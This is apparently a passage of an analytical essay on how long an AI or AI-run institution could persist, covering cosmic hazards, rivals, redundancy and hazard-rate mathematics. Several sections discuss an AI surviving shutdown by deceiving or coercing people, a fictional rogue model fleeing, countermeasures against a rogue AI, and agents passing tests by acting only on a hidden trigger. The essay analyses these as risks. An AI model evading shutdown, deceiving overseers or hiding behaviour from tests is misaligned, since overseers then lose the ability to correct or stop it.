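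Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this bias has little effect on their result. If natural extinction were very likely each year, the few species that survived long enough to study their past would mostly have developed science unusually quickly. They would therefore have short histories, whereas humanity has a long one. In the simplest of their models, correcting for the bias less than doubles the upper bounds. The argument fails if developing science must take nearly 200,000 years, because then any species that survived to study its past would have a long history, however likely extinction was. They consider this implausible because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

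### Vacuum decay

Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it is not, a small region could drop to a lower one, and this change, called vacuum decay, would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Astronomers could never watch it happen elsewhere, because the destruction would arrive almost as soon as the light from it. Vacuum decay is therefore an extreme case of observer bias, since anyone who can look for evidence of it lives where it has not yet happened.

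Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, avoid the bias by using the date of Earth's formation. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last long, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. For example, if regions lasted a billion years on average, a region would be about 55 times less likely to last nine billion years than five billion. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They compare this date with estimates of when habitable planets form, and conclude with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than once per 1.1 billion years on average.

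The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objects that most catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts, can't destroy a planet before it forms. If asteroids were the danger, planets that formed early and late would have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers, so we could infer nothing about the risk from Earth's age. The objection is much weaker for vacuum decay, which could have destroyed our region of space before Earth formed. Tegmark and Bostrom have separate evidence about several other catastrophes. For example, none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years.

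If their bound is right, vacuum decay has less than a 0.1% chance of destroying an AI in the next million years. But it is a common-mode risk, one that would destroy all copies of the AI at once. Copies would help only if the expansion of the universe had carried them too far apart for light to travel between them. Finnveden and colleagues cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years all but the nearest few dozen galaxies will be out of reach.

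### The brightening Sun

The Sun is slowly getting brighter. Finnveden and colleagues cite predictions that this will kill all plants and animals in one to two billion years and that the Sun will swallow Earth in seven to eight billion.

One response would be to move Earth. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so if the Sun became 10% brighter, Earth would have to orbit about 5% farther out to receive the same amount. Astronomers have proposed sending a large asteroid past Earth repeatedly. On each pass, the asteroid's gravity would pull Earth slightly outwards, and the asteroid could then fly past Jupiter to regain the energy it had lost. The plan would need very many passes, and a navigation error on any of them could make the asteroid hit Earth.

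Moving Earth makes most sense for an agent that wants to preserve life there. An agent concerned only with its own survival could leave, and Finnveden and colleagues think that millions of years would be more than enough to reach other solar systems. It could settle a few nearby systems. The settlements could exchange messages within years, but they would have to make everything they needed, including chips.

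### Can thought go on for ever?

Leaving the solar system only postpones the problem, because every star eventually runs out of fuel. A machine can do work only while energy is concentrated somewhere, such as in hot stars or unburnt fuel, and under the second law of thermodynamics, these concentrations disperse over time.

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that thought could continue for ever on a limited supply of energy. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T uses at least

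E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant. In an expanding universe that keeps cooling, T falls towards zero and thought becomes ever cheaper. Dyson's beings would think for a while and then hibernate, letting their surroundings cool before they woke again.

Suppose they use half their remaining energy each time they are awake. They use half of the original supply, then a quarter, then an eighth, and never run out. If the temperature halves during each hibernation, each thought takes half as much energy, so half the energy is enough for the same number of thoughts. If they have a million thoughts in each waking period and there is no last period, they have infinitely many thoughts in total.

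In 2000 the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued that Dyson's scheme would fail in our universe, whose expansion is accelerating. If the acceleration continues, the temperature cannot fall below about 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Once the surroundings reach that minimum, the energy needed for each thought stops falling. An agent that had a million thoughts in one waking period would have half a million in the next and a quarter of a million in the one after, and the total would never exceed two million. If the acceleration stopped, the temperature could keep falling and Dyson's scheme might work.

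The minimum energy requirement applies only to erasing information, and in principle a computer can calculate without erasing anything. But a real machine makes errors, and correcting them means erasing the faulty data. Even a machine that made no errors would eventually start repeating itself if it ran forever with a fixed amount of memory, because it would have only a finite number of possible states.

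These limits rule out the endless survival that Barrow and Tipler's final anthropic principle requires, but they don't prevent an institution from lasting a trillion years, since the smallest stars should still be burning then.

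## Can an agent survive its rivals and its own mistakes?

A rival, unlike an asteroid, can learn of an agent's defences and look for a way around them. Suppose an AI keeps copies of itself in server halls in five cities, and each hall has a 1% chance of burning down in a given year. If the fires are independent, all five halls will burn in the same year once in ten billion years on average. But a saboteur who wants to destroy the AI will try to burn all five on the same night, so the fires would no longer be independent and the calculation wouldn't apply.

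Any gain in capability helps an agent survive natural hazards, but its chances against a rival depend on how capable it is relative to that rival. If each side's chance of winning a conflict is proportional to its capability, an agent three times as capable as its rival has a 75% chance of winning. That chance stays the same if both become ten times as capable, even though either could then deflect asteroids that would once have destroyed it.

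The danger from other agents also depends on an AI's position. At first it would rely on people for power, chips and repairs. Later it might be one of several powerful actors that can manage without people, and eventually one of them might dominate the rest. An AI might never get past the first stage.

### An AI that depends on people

An AI that runs on human infrastructure stops if people switch it off or can no longer keep it running. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, guesses that today's AI systems need the work of tens of millions of people. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as one with enough chips, power stations, factories and robots to keep copying itself if every human died. An AI that killed everyone before AI became self-sufficient would destroy itself too.

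Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* about when that point will come. Cotra thinks it will probably come within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee argues that a robot is a poor substitute for a human body if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week. He expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs and leave the rest to people. Even the remainder would need a large workforce, because those jobs are scattered across mines, forests and telephone poles around the world. Textbooks also leave out much of what workers know. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

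Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems to do this work because it is profitable, and that a quick learner could start badly and improve by trial and error. She thinks today's robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies. She also takes seriously the possibility that a superintelligent AI would bypass ordinary robots by inventing tiny self-copying machines.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, asks how fast industry could grow once AI can do human cognitive work. Using American data on what 402 industries buy from each other, he calculates that if robots did all the work, output could double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. But somebody would have to build the robots and automated factories first. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and robot production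 to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Lee expects the step from a working prototype to 100 million or more cheap, durable robots to take 10 to 20 years. Binder's calculation gives a reason to think this step could be faster, but it assumes that capable robots can be built at a reasonable price, which Lee doubts.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that growth in physical industry would start later and proceed more slowly than growth in AI's cognitive abilities. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but a new factory takes a year or more to build. In the meantime, AI could direct human workers, which Forethought tentatively estimates would raise physical output about tenfold. For years, then, an AI may be far more intelligent than any human but still unable to replace the electrical transformers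 it relies on for power. During those years, its survival would depend on whether people want to keep it running and on how well it can persuade, pay or deceive them. Cotra points out that once an AI needs only a few thousand people, it might get by with workers it has coerced or won over.

People can stop an AI in a single data centre by cutting the power, but an AI that has spread around the world is harder to stop. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considers three extreme measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice: damaging electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. A windowless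 building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable. However, he leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and considers an AI that can function without human maintainers. An AI that still needed them could escape every attempt to delete it and then fail because nobody repaired the power grid. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency brakes, but that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

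People may also switch off the wrong AI. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who was responsible. Confusion about this could protect a guilty AI for a while or get an innocent one shut down.

### Several powerful AIs

An AI with its own mines, power stations and factories can do without people's cooperation, but it may have rivals that can too. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, and industrial production can be turned into weapons. An AI that was safe from its rivals two years ago may therefore be unable to defend itself against them now.

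War between such AIs could be rational for the side that starts it. Suppose North and South are equally strong today, but South's industry doubles every year and North's every two years. In four years South will be four times as strong as North. A war would destroy a fifth of everything, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. If North attacks now, it can expect half of what is left, or 40% of the present total. If it waits four years and the two then divide everything according to strength, it will get only a 20% share.

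Both would do better if South promised North a permanent 45% share, since South would keep 55% and could expect only 40% from a war. But in four years South will be strong enough to break the promise. North attacks because it correctly predicts this, so greater intelligence doesn't help either of them.

Finnveden and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, list commitment problems of this kind as one of three possible reasons for rational agents to fight. They suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise and give those systems the military power to enforce it. North and South would each need a way to check that the systems had the agreed goals. If the scheme worked, the AI systems would be the dominant power, and North and South would survive as long as the systems kept to the agreement.

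If they fight instead, there may be little left for the winner. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* discusses the view that AI systems loyal to people could fight as hard as rogue ones, so the outcome would depend mainly on how many were on each side. It adds that such a war might devastate the Earth. An AI could then win and still lose the factories it needs to keep running.

### The case for a dominant institution

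Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution that has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of AI agents that reliably share its goals, and tries to keep its power. They argue that no other actor on Earth could overthrow it.

The argument starts from how governments have fallen. Foreign enemies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Leaders die and their successors want something else, and armies mutiny or stand aside while others rebel. An institution that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies, its AI agents would not age, and its soldiers would share its goals. Since AI agents would do all the essential work, a strike by everyone else would not hurt it. Other people and AI systems could threaten it only by doing something harmful, and the institution could watch for that.

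At the extreme, it could assign one AI agent to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues cite a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for renting chips that together do roughly as many calculations as a human brain, or more. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world economy produces. They expect computing to become much cheaper and the world much richer. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be $7 trillion a year.

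They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would have to prevent anyone from acquiring enough military or destructive power to challenge it, and from settling space beyond its reach. It might also have to suppress any arguments or technologies that could make its own agents disloyal.

Finnveden and colleagues call the parts of the argument about preserving information and preventing disruption "solid". They are less certain that anyone can build AI systems with the intended goals and keep those goals from changing, though they know of no convincing objection to complete stability. They think there is at least a 20% chance that a society that stays stable for a trillion years is feasible.

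They also name exceptions, such as aliens who might be stronger than the institution when the two first meet. The models they cite suggest that this meeting is probably billions of years away. Their main uncertainty about how little control would be enough is cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage where power is centralised but not where it is dispersed.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption of dominance. This assumption makes the technical problem easier, since an institution without competitors can ban less trustworthy AI systems and spend years studying its own. It also leaves out the most dangerous stage, which is becoming dominant. The argument is therefore much better evidence that a dominant AI could last than that a given AI will.

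### Five copies of a bit

Finnveden and colleagues rely on error correction to preserve the institution's goals exactly. The simplest method is to store several copies and go by the majority. Suppose the institution keeps five copies of a single bit, which is either 0 or 1, and each copy has a 0.001 chance of being wrong at the time of a check. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies are wrong. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the probability is about

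10 × 0.001³ = 0.00000001

or one in 100 million. The cases with four or five wrong copies add almost nothing.

If the institution checks the copies every day and resets all five to the majority value, it will make about 365 million checks in a million years and should expect three or four wrong majorities. With eleven copies, six would have to be wrong at once, so roughly doubling the storage makes a wrong majority about 20 million times less likely at each check. The chance of any wrong majority in a million years falls to about one in six million.

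These calculations assume that the copies fail independently. Suppose instead that all the copies run the same software, and a fault in it makes every copy wrong once in a million checks. With five copies, the majority is now wrong about 100 times as often as before. Adding copies no longer helps, because even a thousand would all be wrong once in a million checks.

The repair system can also cause such a fault. If the program that compares the copies misreads a 1 as a 0, it will overwrite five correct copies with a wrong value, and the next day's check will find that they all agree. Finnveden and colleagues point out that events that cause many errors at once, such as earthquakes, are usually noticeable, so the institution can replace a lost copy from the others, but a faulty repair program may leave no visible sign. The institution could protect itself by keeping some copies that the program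 can't alter and by using different designs for different copies, so that no single fault affects them all.

The reliability of real storage is also hard to know. The computer scientist David Rosenthal, in an article excerpted by Digital Scholarship, asks how many copies would give a petabyte of data, or eight thousand trillion bits, a 50% chance of surviving a century undamaged. He calls this "a surprisingly hard question to answer". If the bits failed independently, each would need a 50% chance of lasting 800,000 trillion years, about 60 million times the age of the universe. Engineers who watched a thousand such collections for a year would expect only about seven errors. Even then, they would probably miss a shared fault that occurred once in a thousand years.

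Preserving goals also takes more than keeping the bits correct. *Achieving Digital Permanence* (Blum and Beyer, 2018) distinguishes the integrity of data, meaning that stored values stay accurate and consistent, from permanence, which also requires that the data stay relevant and accessible. An institution that could no longer read its stored goals could not follow them, even if the bits were intact.

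### Goals that change

An agent's goals can also change while its hardware is working correctly. Finnveden and colleagues explain that error correction keeps stored data intact and programs running correctly, but an agent that acts in the world has to learn. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if the same is true of an AI, new experience might occasionally shift its goals.

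The meaning of a goal can also change, so an agent can lose its original goals even if all its machines survive. Suppose the railway's agent has the goal of running trains on time, and engineers replace the trains with small driverless cars that leave whenever somebody gets in. The agent has to decide what "on time" now means, and two copies of it may decide differently.

As a safeguard, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution start a fresh copy of the original system whenever a difficult case arises, explain the case to it and follow its judgement. The explanation might sway the copy, so the institution could start several, present the facts to each in a different order and compare their answers. It could also reset its other systems often. Less experienced copies would supervise any systems that needed a long memory, and could stop them from doing anything catastrophic.

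The institution could also test its agents in simulated crises. But an agent can pass every test if it misbehaves only when it sees a signal that the testers can't produce. For example, it might wait for the two prime factors of a particular number more than 600 digits long. The factors might be far too hard for the testers to find, but an agent shown them could confirm them with one multiplication. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising agents whenever they meet such an input, or reading their intentions from their internal calculations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AI systems transparent enough to be read this way.

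All these safeguards take time and sacrifice knowledge. A dominant institution can bear these losses, but an AI that wipes its engineers' memories every week will probably lose to a rival that lets them learn. Tests of an agent's goals may also miss the changes among physical components that substrate-needs convergence predicts.

### Upgrades, gambles and accidents

An AI that designs its own successor faces the same problem as its human makers, because the successor may not share its goals. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a fictional rogue model that considers building a successor too risky, and instead flees and tries to survive with the abilities it already has.

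Refusing to upgrade is safe only if rivals also refuse. Suppose ten rivals each attempt an upgrade that has a 20% chance of ruining them. The chance that all ten fail is about one in ten million, so an AI that holds back will almost certainly face at least one stronger rival, and eight on average. It may therefore accept a risk of ruin that it would have rejected without rivals.

An agent may also risk its own destruction because doing so serves its goal. Suppose a factory-running AI values every unit of output equally and can try a new process that has an even chance of permanently tripling its output or destroying it. On average the process multiplies output by 1.5, so the AI accepts. If it accepts ten such gambles, its expected output is about 58 times the original level, but its chance of surviving them all is 1 in 1,024. The AI has made no mistake by its own standards, yet a less intelligent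 one might have survived longer because it didn't notice the opportunities.

Agents with other goals would refuse a gamble that could either triple their resources or destroy them. An AI that wants to keep one railway running, for example, would gain little from the extra resources and lose everything if it were destroyed. Finnveden and colleagues expect stability to appeal to those who value additional wealth less and less as they gain more. They think it would also appeal to those who always want more, because most resources are in space and securing them would take a very long time. This gives an agent a reason to avoid gambles with poor odds, but it might still take a favourable enough one.

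Careful agents can have accidents too. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however careful the operators are. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody foresees, and one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices can make things worse because they add more interactions. A more intelligent operator would foresee more of the interactions, but it could also build more complicated systems, so its accident rate might go up or down.

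An institution that constantly tests, resets and repairs itself could be a system of this kind. It would be safer if its sites ran different software and waited before adopting each other's changes, so that a fault had time to appear at one site before it reached the rest. However, distant sites may then diverge. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution with complex goals would probably prefer to have a central source interpret them for everyone, though they acknowledge that this creates a single point of failure. They suggest using several interpreters that settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

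### Technologies that destroy their inventors

Some inventions might be so destructive that any civilisation that discovers them is likely to perish. In 2019 Bostrom called this possibility the vulnerable world hypothesis. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes his definition: if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what is forbidden, there is no reliable way to solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

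Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Nielsen observes that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so energy isn't what makes the weapons expensive. Nielsen also argues that easy ways of destroying the world could exist even though none has arisen naturally, because natural processes try arrangements of matter at random and have covered only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. An intelligent agent can use its understanding to search where the dangerous arrangements are likely to be.

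He also imagines a planet where the air is carbon dioxide and the sand is magnesium, each grain protected by a thin inert coating. Nobody there has seen a fire, because carbon dioxide normally puts fires out. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, any of them could start a fire that spread across the planet.

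Nielsen warns that terms such as "governance" and "diverse motivations" may not fit beings very different from humans. An AI civilisation made up of copies with the same goals might contain nobody who wanted to destroy it. But it could also be enormous. With a billion agents, each having a 1 in 100 million chance per year of malfunctioning badly enough to use an easily made weapon, it would face an average of ten such attempts a year. Rival AIs would be in even greater danger, because nobody could police them all.

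The dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would have left the semi-anarchic condition. It could prevent others from building such weapons, and they point out that any civilisation that wanted to avoid destruction would have to deal with the same threat. Policing others would not protect the institution from its own research, though, and they mention that its own physicists might set off vacuum decay by accident. They think such dangerous actions are rare and that the institution would need few resources to take extra care with them. But it would have to recognise the danger first, and a chemist on Nielsen's planet could light the first fire without knowing that fire was possible.

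## How do small risks add up over long periods?

An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting through each year has only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand years. The probability that something destroys it in a given year, if it has lasted until then, is its hazard rate. If the hazard rate is the same every year, call it k, the chances of getting through each year multiply:

P(surviving T years) = (1 − k)^T

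The sum of these probabilities for every T from 1 upwards is the agent's average lifespan in complete years, which is 1/k − 1. With a risk of one in a million per year, that is 999,999 years. Only about 37% of agents reach the average, because a few very long lives raise it, and half are gone by about 0.69/k years. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an agent needs a hazard rate below about 1 in 9.5 million per year.

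### Can an agent last for ever?

If the hazard rate never changes, destruction is only a matter of time, since (1 − k)^T falls towards zero however small k is. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, points out that an agent can hope to last for ever only if its yearly chance of survival rises towards 100%. The risk also has to fall fast enough. An agent that faces risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on in successive years survives T of them with probability

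1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1)

so its chance of lasting 99 years is 1% and its chance of lasting for ever is zero. If the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, its chance of survival falls towards 50% but never below it.

As long as no single year brings certain destruction, an agent has some chance of lasting for ever if its yearly risks have a finite sum, and otherwise none. For example, yearly risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 0.64, while the sum of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit.

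An agent has some chance of surviving forever if its yearly risks of death add up to a finite total. In that case, there must be a year after which the remaining risks add up to less than a half. The chance of dying in any of a set of years is at most the sum of the risks in those years, so an agent that reaches that year has a better than even chance of lasting forever, and it has some chance of reaching it. If the total is infinite, the chance of surviving forever is zero. The chance of surviving a year with risk k is 1 − k, which is never more than e^(−k), so the chance of surviving a series of years is at most e raised to minus the sum of their risks, which falls to zero as the sum grows.

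Eubanks measures the danger of an endless future in "years at risk". If each year is 60% as dangerous as the one before, the whole future is as dangerous as two and a half years like the first. An agent with a 90% chance of surviving the first year would then have about a 77% chance of surviving forever.

### How many copies are enough?

An agent can lower its risk by keeping copies. With only one copy, an agent that faces yearly risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is certain to be destroyed eventually. If it keeps a second copy that fails independently, and uses the surviving copy to replace a lost one before the next year begins, it perishes only when both fail in the same year. Its yearly risks then become 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which gives it an even chance of surviving forever.

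Usually the risk to each copy won't fall by itself. If each copy has a fixed chance µ of failing in each period, N independent copies all fail in the same period with probability µ^N. Any fixed number of copies will eventually fail together, so the number has to keep growing. Eubanks shows that adding one copy a year is enough to give an agent a chance of lasting for ever. Even if each copy has a 50% chance of failing every year, an agent that starts with one copy has about a 29% chance of lasting for ever.

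Much slower growth will also do. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, prove that an agent has some chance of lasting for ever if the number of copies in period t is

N(t) = log_a(t), where 1 < a < 1/µ

The logarithm log_a t is the power to which a must be raised to give t, so it grows very slowly. With log_a t copies, the risk in period t is µ^(log_a t), which equals t^(log_a µ). Because a is less than 1/µ, the exponent log_a µ is below −1. A sum of terms 1/t^b is finite whenever b is greater than 1, so the sum of the risks is finite. The formula gives zero copies when t is 1, so the agent has to start the count at a larger t, where the formula gives at least one copy.

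Suppose an agent maintains log_a(t) copies of itself in century t, and each copy has an independent 10% risk of being destroyed per century. The agent has a chance of surviving forever only if a is less than 10. If a is the square root of 10, the risk of losing every copy in century t is 1/t². An agent that starts counting at century 10 with two copies, and rounds fractions up, needs 8 copies after a million years, 14 after a billion and 20 after a trillion. Its chance of surviving forever is at least 90%. If a were 10, the agent would have about half as many copies, but the risk would be about 1/t and it would be certain to be destroyed eventually.

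These results depend on replacing lost copies quickly. Suppose an agent has five copies, each with a 10% risk of failing per century. All five fail in the same century with probability 1 in 100,000, so the agent lasts about 10 million years on average if it replaces its losses every century. If it never replaces any, the last copy survives for about 2,200 years on average.

Some butterflies depend on replacement in the same way. *Mitigating x-risk through modularity* describes species that live in small groups in separate meadows, where a storm or a plant disease can wipe out any one group. Each species survives because stray butterflies resettle empty meadows faster than disasters empty them. Copies of an AI likewise need to be far enough apart to avoid the same disasters but close enough to replace each other. Copies far enough apart to escape vacuum decay could never replace each other.

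The agent also has to notice its losses. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* calculates that data stored on a pair of disks have a 79% chance of being lost within 50 years if nobody checks the disks for hidden faults. Checking each disk three times a year lowers this to 0.8%, if the disks fail independently.

### When copies fail together

Copies often share a weakness. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, its backup across the river took over as planned, but staff could not get through the chaos in the streets to reach it, and eventually it stopped too. If an operator encrypts every copy with the same key, losing the key makes all of them useless, even if they are on different continents.

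The same study of storage estimates the effect of failures that make further failures more likely. If a copy fails once every M years on average and takes R years to replace, r copies last on average about

M × (αM/R)^(r − 1)

where α is 1 for independent copies and smaller if one failure hastens the next. Three independent copies that each fail once a decade and take ten days to replace would last about 1.3 million years. If α is 0.1, meaning that the next failure comes ten times as soon, they last only about 13,000 years. A fourth copy would still multiply that by 36, so adding copies can make up for a moderate degree of correlation.

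Extra copies cannot protect against a common-mode risk, which destroys every copy at once. Suppose the agent with five copies also faces a shared risk of 1 in 10,000 per century. Its total risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000 per century, and its average lifetime falls from 10 million years to about 0.9 million. A sixth copy would raise the average lifetime to about 0.99 million years, but no number of copies could raise it above 1 million. Halving the shared risk while keeping five copies would raise it to about 1.7 million years.

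Engineers see the same pattern over much shorter periods. Jones (2024), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, says common causes typically account for about a tenth of all failures. If a machine has a 10% chance of failing during a mission, and a tenth of that risk is shared, adding a second identical machine lowers the chance that both fail to about 1.8%. With a third, the chance that all fail drops to 1.07%, and with a fourth, only to 1.01%. Jones recommends machines with different technologies and manufacturers, so that fewer faults affect all of them.

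A weakness does much less harm if only some of the copies share it. Sandberg and Armstrong consider the case where a fixed share of the copies always live or die together. If that share is half, 14 copies are as safe as 8 independent ones, because 7 of them count as a single copy and the other 7 count separately. The number of copies an agent needs still grows only logarithmically with time.

Sandberg and Armstrong suggest guarding against faults in the repair system by having several independent repair systems, further systems to repair those, and so on. They accept that outside threats to all copies would eventually outweigh the risk of separate accidents. If such a threat has even a tiny constant probability, endless survival is impossible.

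### One intelligent system

Eubanks compares the strategy of keeping many copies with that of a single system becoming steadily better at predicting danger. He illustrates both with a game in which the surroundings are helpful, neutral or deadly on each turn, and the agent must decide whether to act before it knows which. It can sit out any number of turns, but it extends its life only by acting on a helpful one.

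Suppose acting is safe on every odd turn except multiples of 999. An agent that has concluded that odd turns are safe will act successfully 499 times and then die on turn 999. In a large population with varied habits, some agents will happen not to act on that turn, and their descendants can replace the dead. A single agent has to discover the exception before turn 999, which requires a theory that explains more than its own successes so far.

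The agent also has to predict its own behavior. An agent that can rewrite its own program might remove whatever makes it avoid danger. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and Eubanks infers that no general method can determine whether a self-modifying agent will eventually destroy itself. He then treats the probability that a randomly chosen program stops as lowering any such agent's chance of survival. That step is hard to accept, because nobody builds an agent by choosing a program at random. Eubanks grants that engineers can often prove what a particular program will do, so an agent could limit itself to changes it can check.

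An AI could both keep copies of itself and study the threats that all the copies share. Better prediction would help most with those shared threats once separate accidents had become rare.

### How low could an AI's risk be?

Nobody has measured the hazard rate of an advanced AI. In 2025 a contributor to a web forum suggested that k might be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a trillion per year for a state of affairs that an AI had locked in. The contributor called this range a rough guess and gave it about a 50% chance of containing the true value.

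| Yearly risk | Average duration | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About 100,000 years | About 0.005% |
| 1 in a trillion | About a trillion years | About 99.9999% |

The higher figure comes from telephone and electricity systems, whose engineers aim to keep them working 99.999% of the time, or all but about five minutes a year. This standard doesn't measure the chance that a system will stop for good. The lower figure rests on the idea that AI systems might be orders of magnitude better than people at preventing catastrophes. Neither figure is based on evidence about machines that have to run for a million years.

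The guess also covers cases where the AI chooses to end the lock-in. An AI might lock in an arrangement as a means to some further goal, then drop it after finding a better means. This would not harm the AI, and a more intelligent AI might do it sooner. The hazard rate could also change over time, starting high while the AI had rivals on Earth, falling as it spread through space, and rising again if it met other civilisations.

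Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that are supposed to last millions of years and perhaps trillions. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per year would be far too high for them. Even at 1 in a trillion per year, an institution would have only a 37% chance of lasting a trillion years. For a better than even chance, it would need an average risk from all causes combined of less than about 0.7 in a trillion per year.

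### Weighing long futures against short ones

People who compare possible futures often multiply the probability of each by how long it would last. An unlikely outcome that lasts a trillion years can then outweigh almost any brief one. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI locks in a harmful state for a trillion years, and a 50% chance of an equally harmful state that ends by itself after a thousand years. If the lock-in has no yearly risk of ending early, it accounts for a billion expected years of harm, and the brief state accounts for 500.

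If the lock-in has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending each year, it lasts about 100,000 years on average and accounts for only 100 expected years of harm. The brief state accounts for nearly 500 at the same yearly risk. If the risk is 1 in a trillion per year, the lock-in accounts for about 630 million expected years and is by far the greater concern. The two are about equal at 1 in 500,000 per year, so which one is worse depends on a yearly risk that nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude.

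If the two extreme values of k are equally likely, the lock-in would account for about 315 million expected years of harm, nearly all of them from the case in which k is very low. If the AI spread outwards at a steady speed, the volume it controlled would grow with the cube of time, and low values of k would matter even more. So anyone who dismisses the lock-in because its expected duration is finite has to be confident that k isn't tiny.

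Persistent risk also limits the value of a precaution that lowers risk for only one century. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* describes a model that discounts the value of each century by the chance that extinction has already happened. If the risk is always 20% per century, surviving this century secures five centuries on average, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% raises the chance of securing those five centuries by two percentage points, which is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk is always 1%, surviving secures 100 centuries on average, but cutting this century's risk by the same proportion, to 0.9%, is also worth a tenth of a century.

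The same arithmetic applies to an AI that protects itself for one century. If the AI instead cuts the risk per century by a tenth permanently, the gain is larger when the risk is already low. A cut from 20% to 18% adds about half a century to the expected future, while a cut from 1% to 0.9% adds about 11 centuries.

### When nobody knows the risk

When the yearly risk of destruction is uncertain, long survival is more likely than the average risk suggests. Suppose an agent's risk is the same every year and is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 2,000, and a known risk of that size would give the agent about a 0.7% chance of lasting 10,000 years. But the agent's actual chance is about 50%, because it has a 99% chance of lasting that long if the risk is 1 in a million and almost no chance if it is 1 in 1,000.

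Averaging the rates before calculating survival is a mistake. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, studied the effect of uncertainty about a constant risk to explain why people and animals discount future rewards as they do. If the risk is known, the chance of receiving a reward falls exponentially with delay, but if it is unknown, the effective risk rate falls over time. This happens even if no agent becomes safer, because agents facing high risks tend to drop out early, leaving a growing share of agents facing low risks.

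The effect can be enormous. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the formula that results from one way of spreading belief over possible rates:

P(surviving t years) = 1/(1 + mt)

Suppose the rate of fatal events is uncertain, and the probability assigned to a rate declines exponentially as the rate increases, with an average of m. If m is 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of lasting a million years is about 1%. If the rate were known to be 1 in 10,000, the chance would be about 1 in 10⁴³. Under the assumed distribution, the agent will still perish eventually, but its expected lifetime is infinite because rates very close to zero get enough weight. This infinite expectation comes from the choice of distribution, and no observation supports it.

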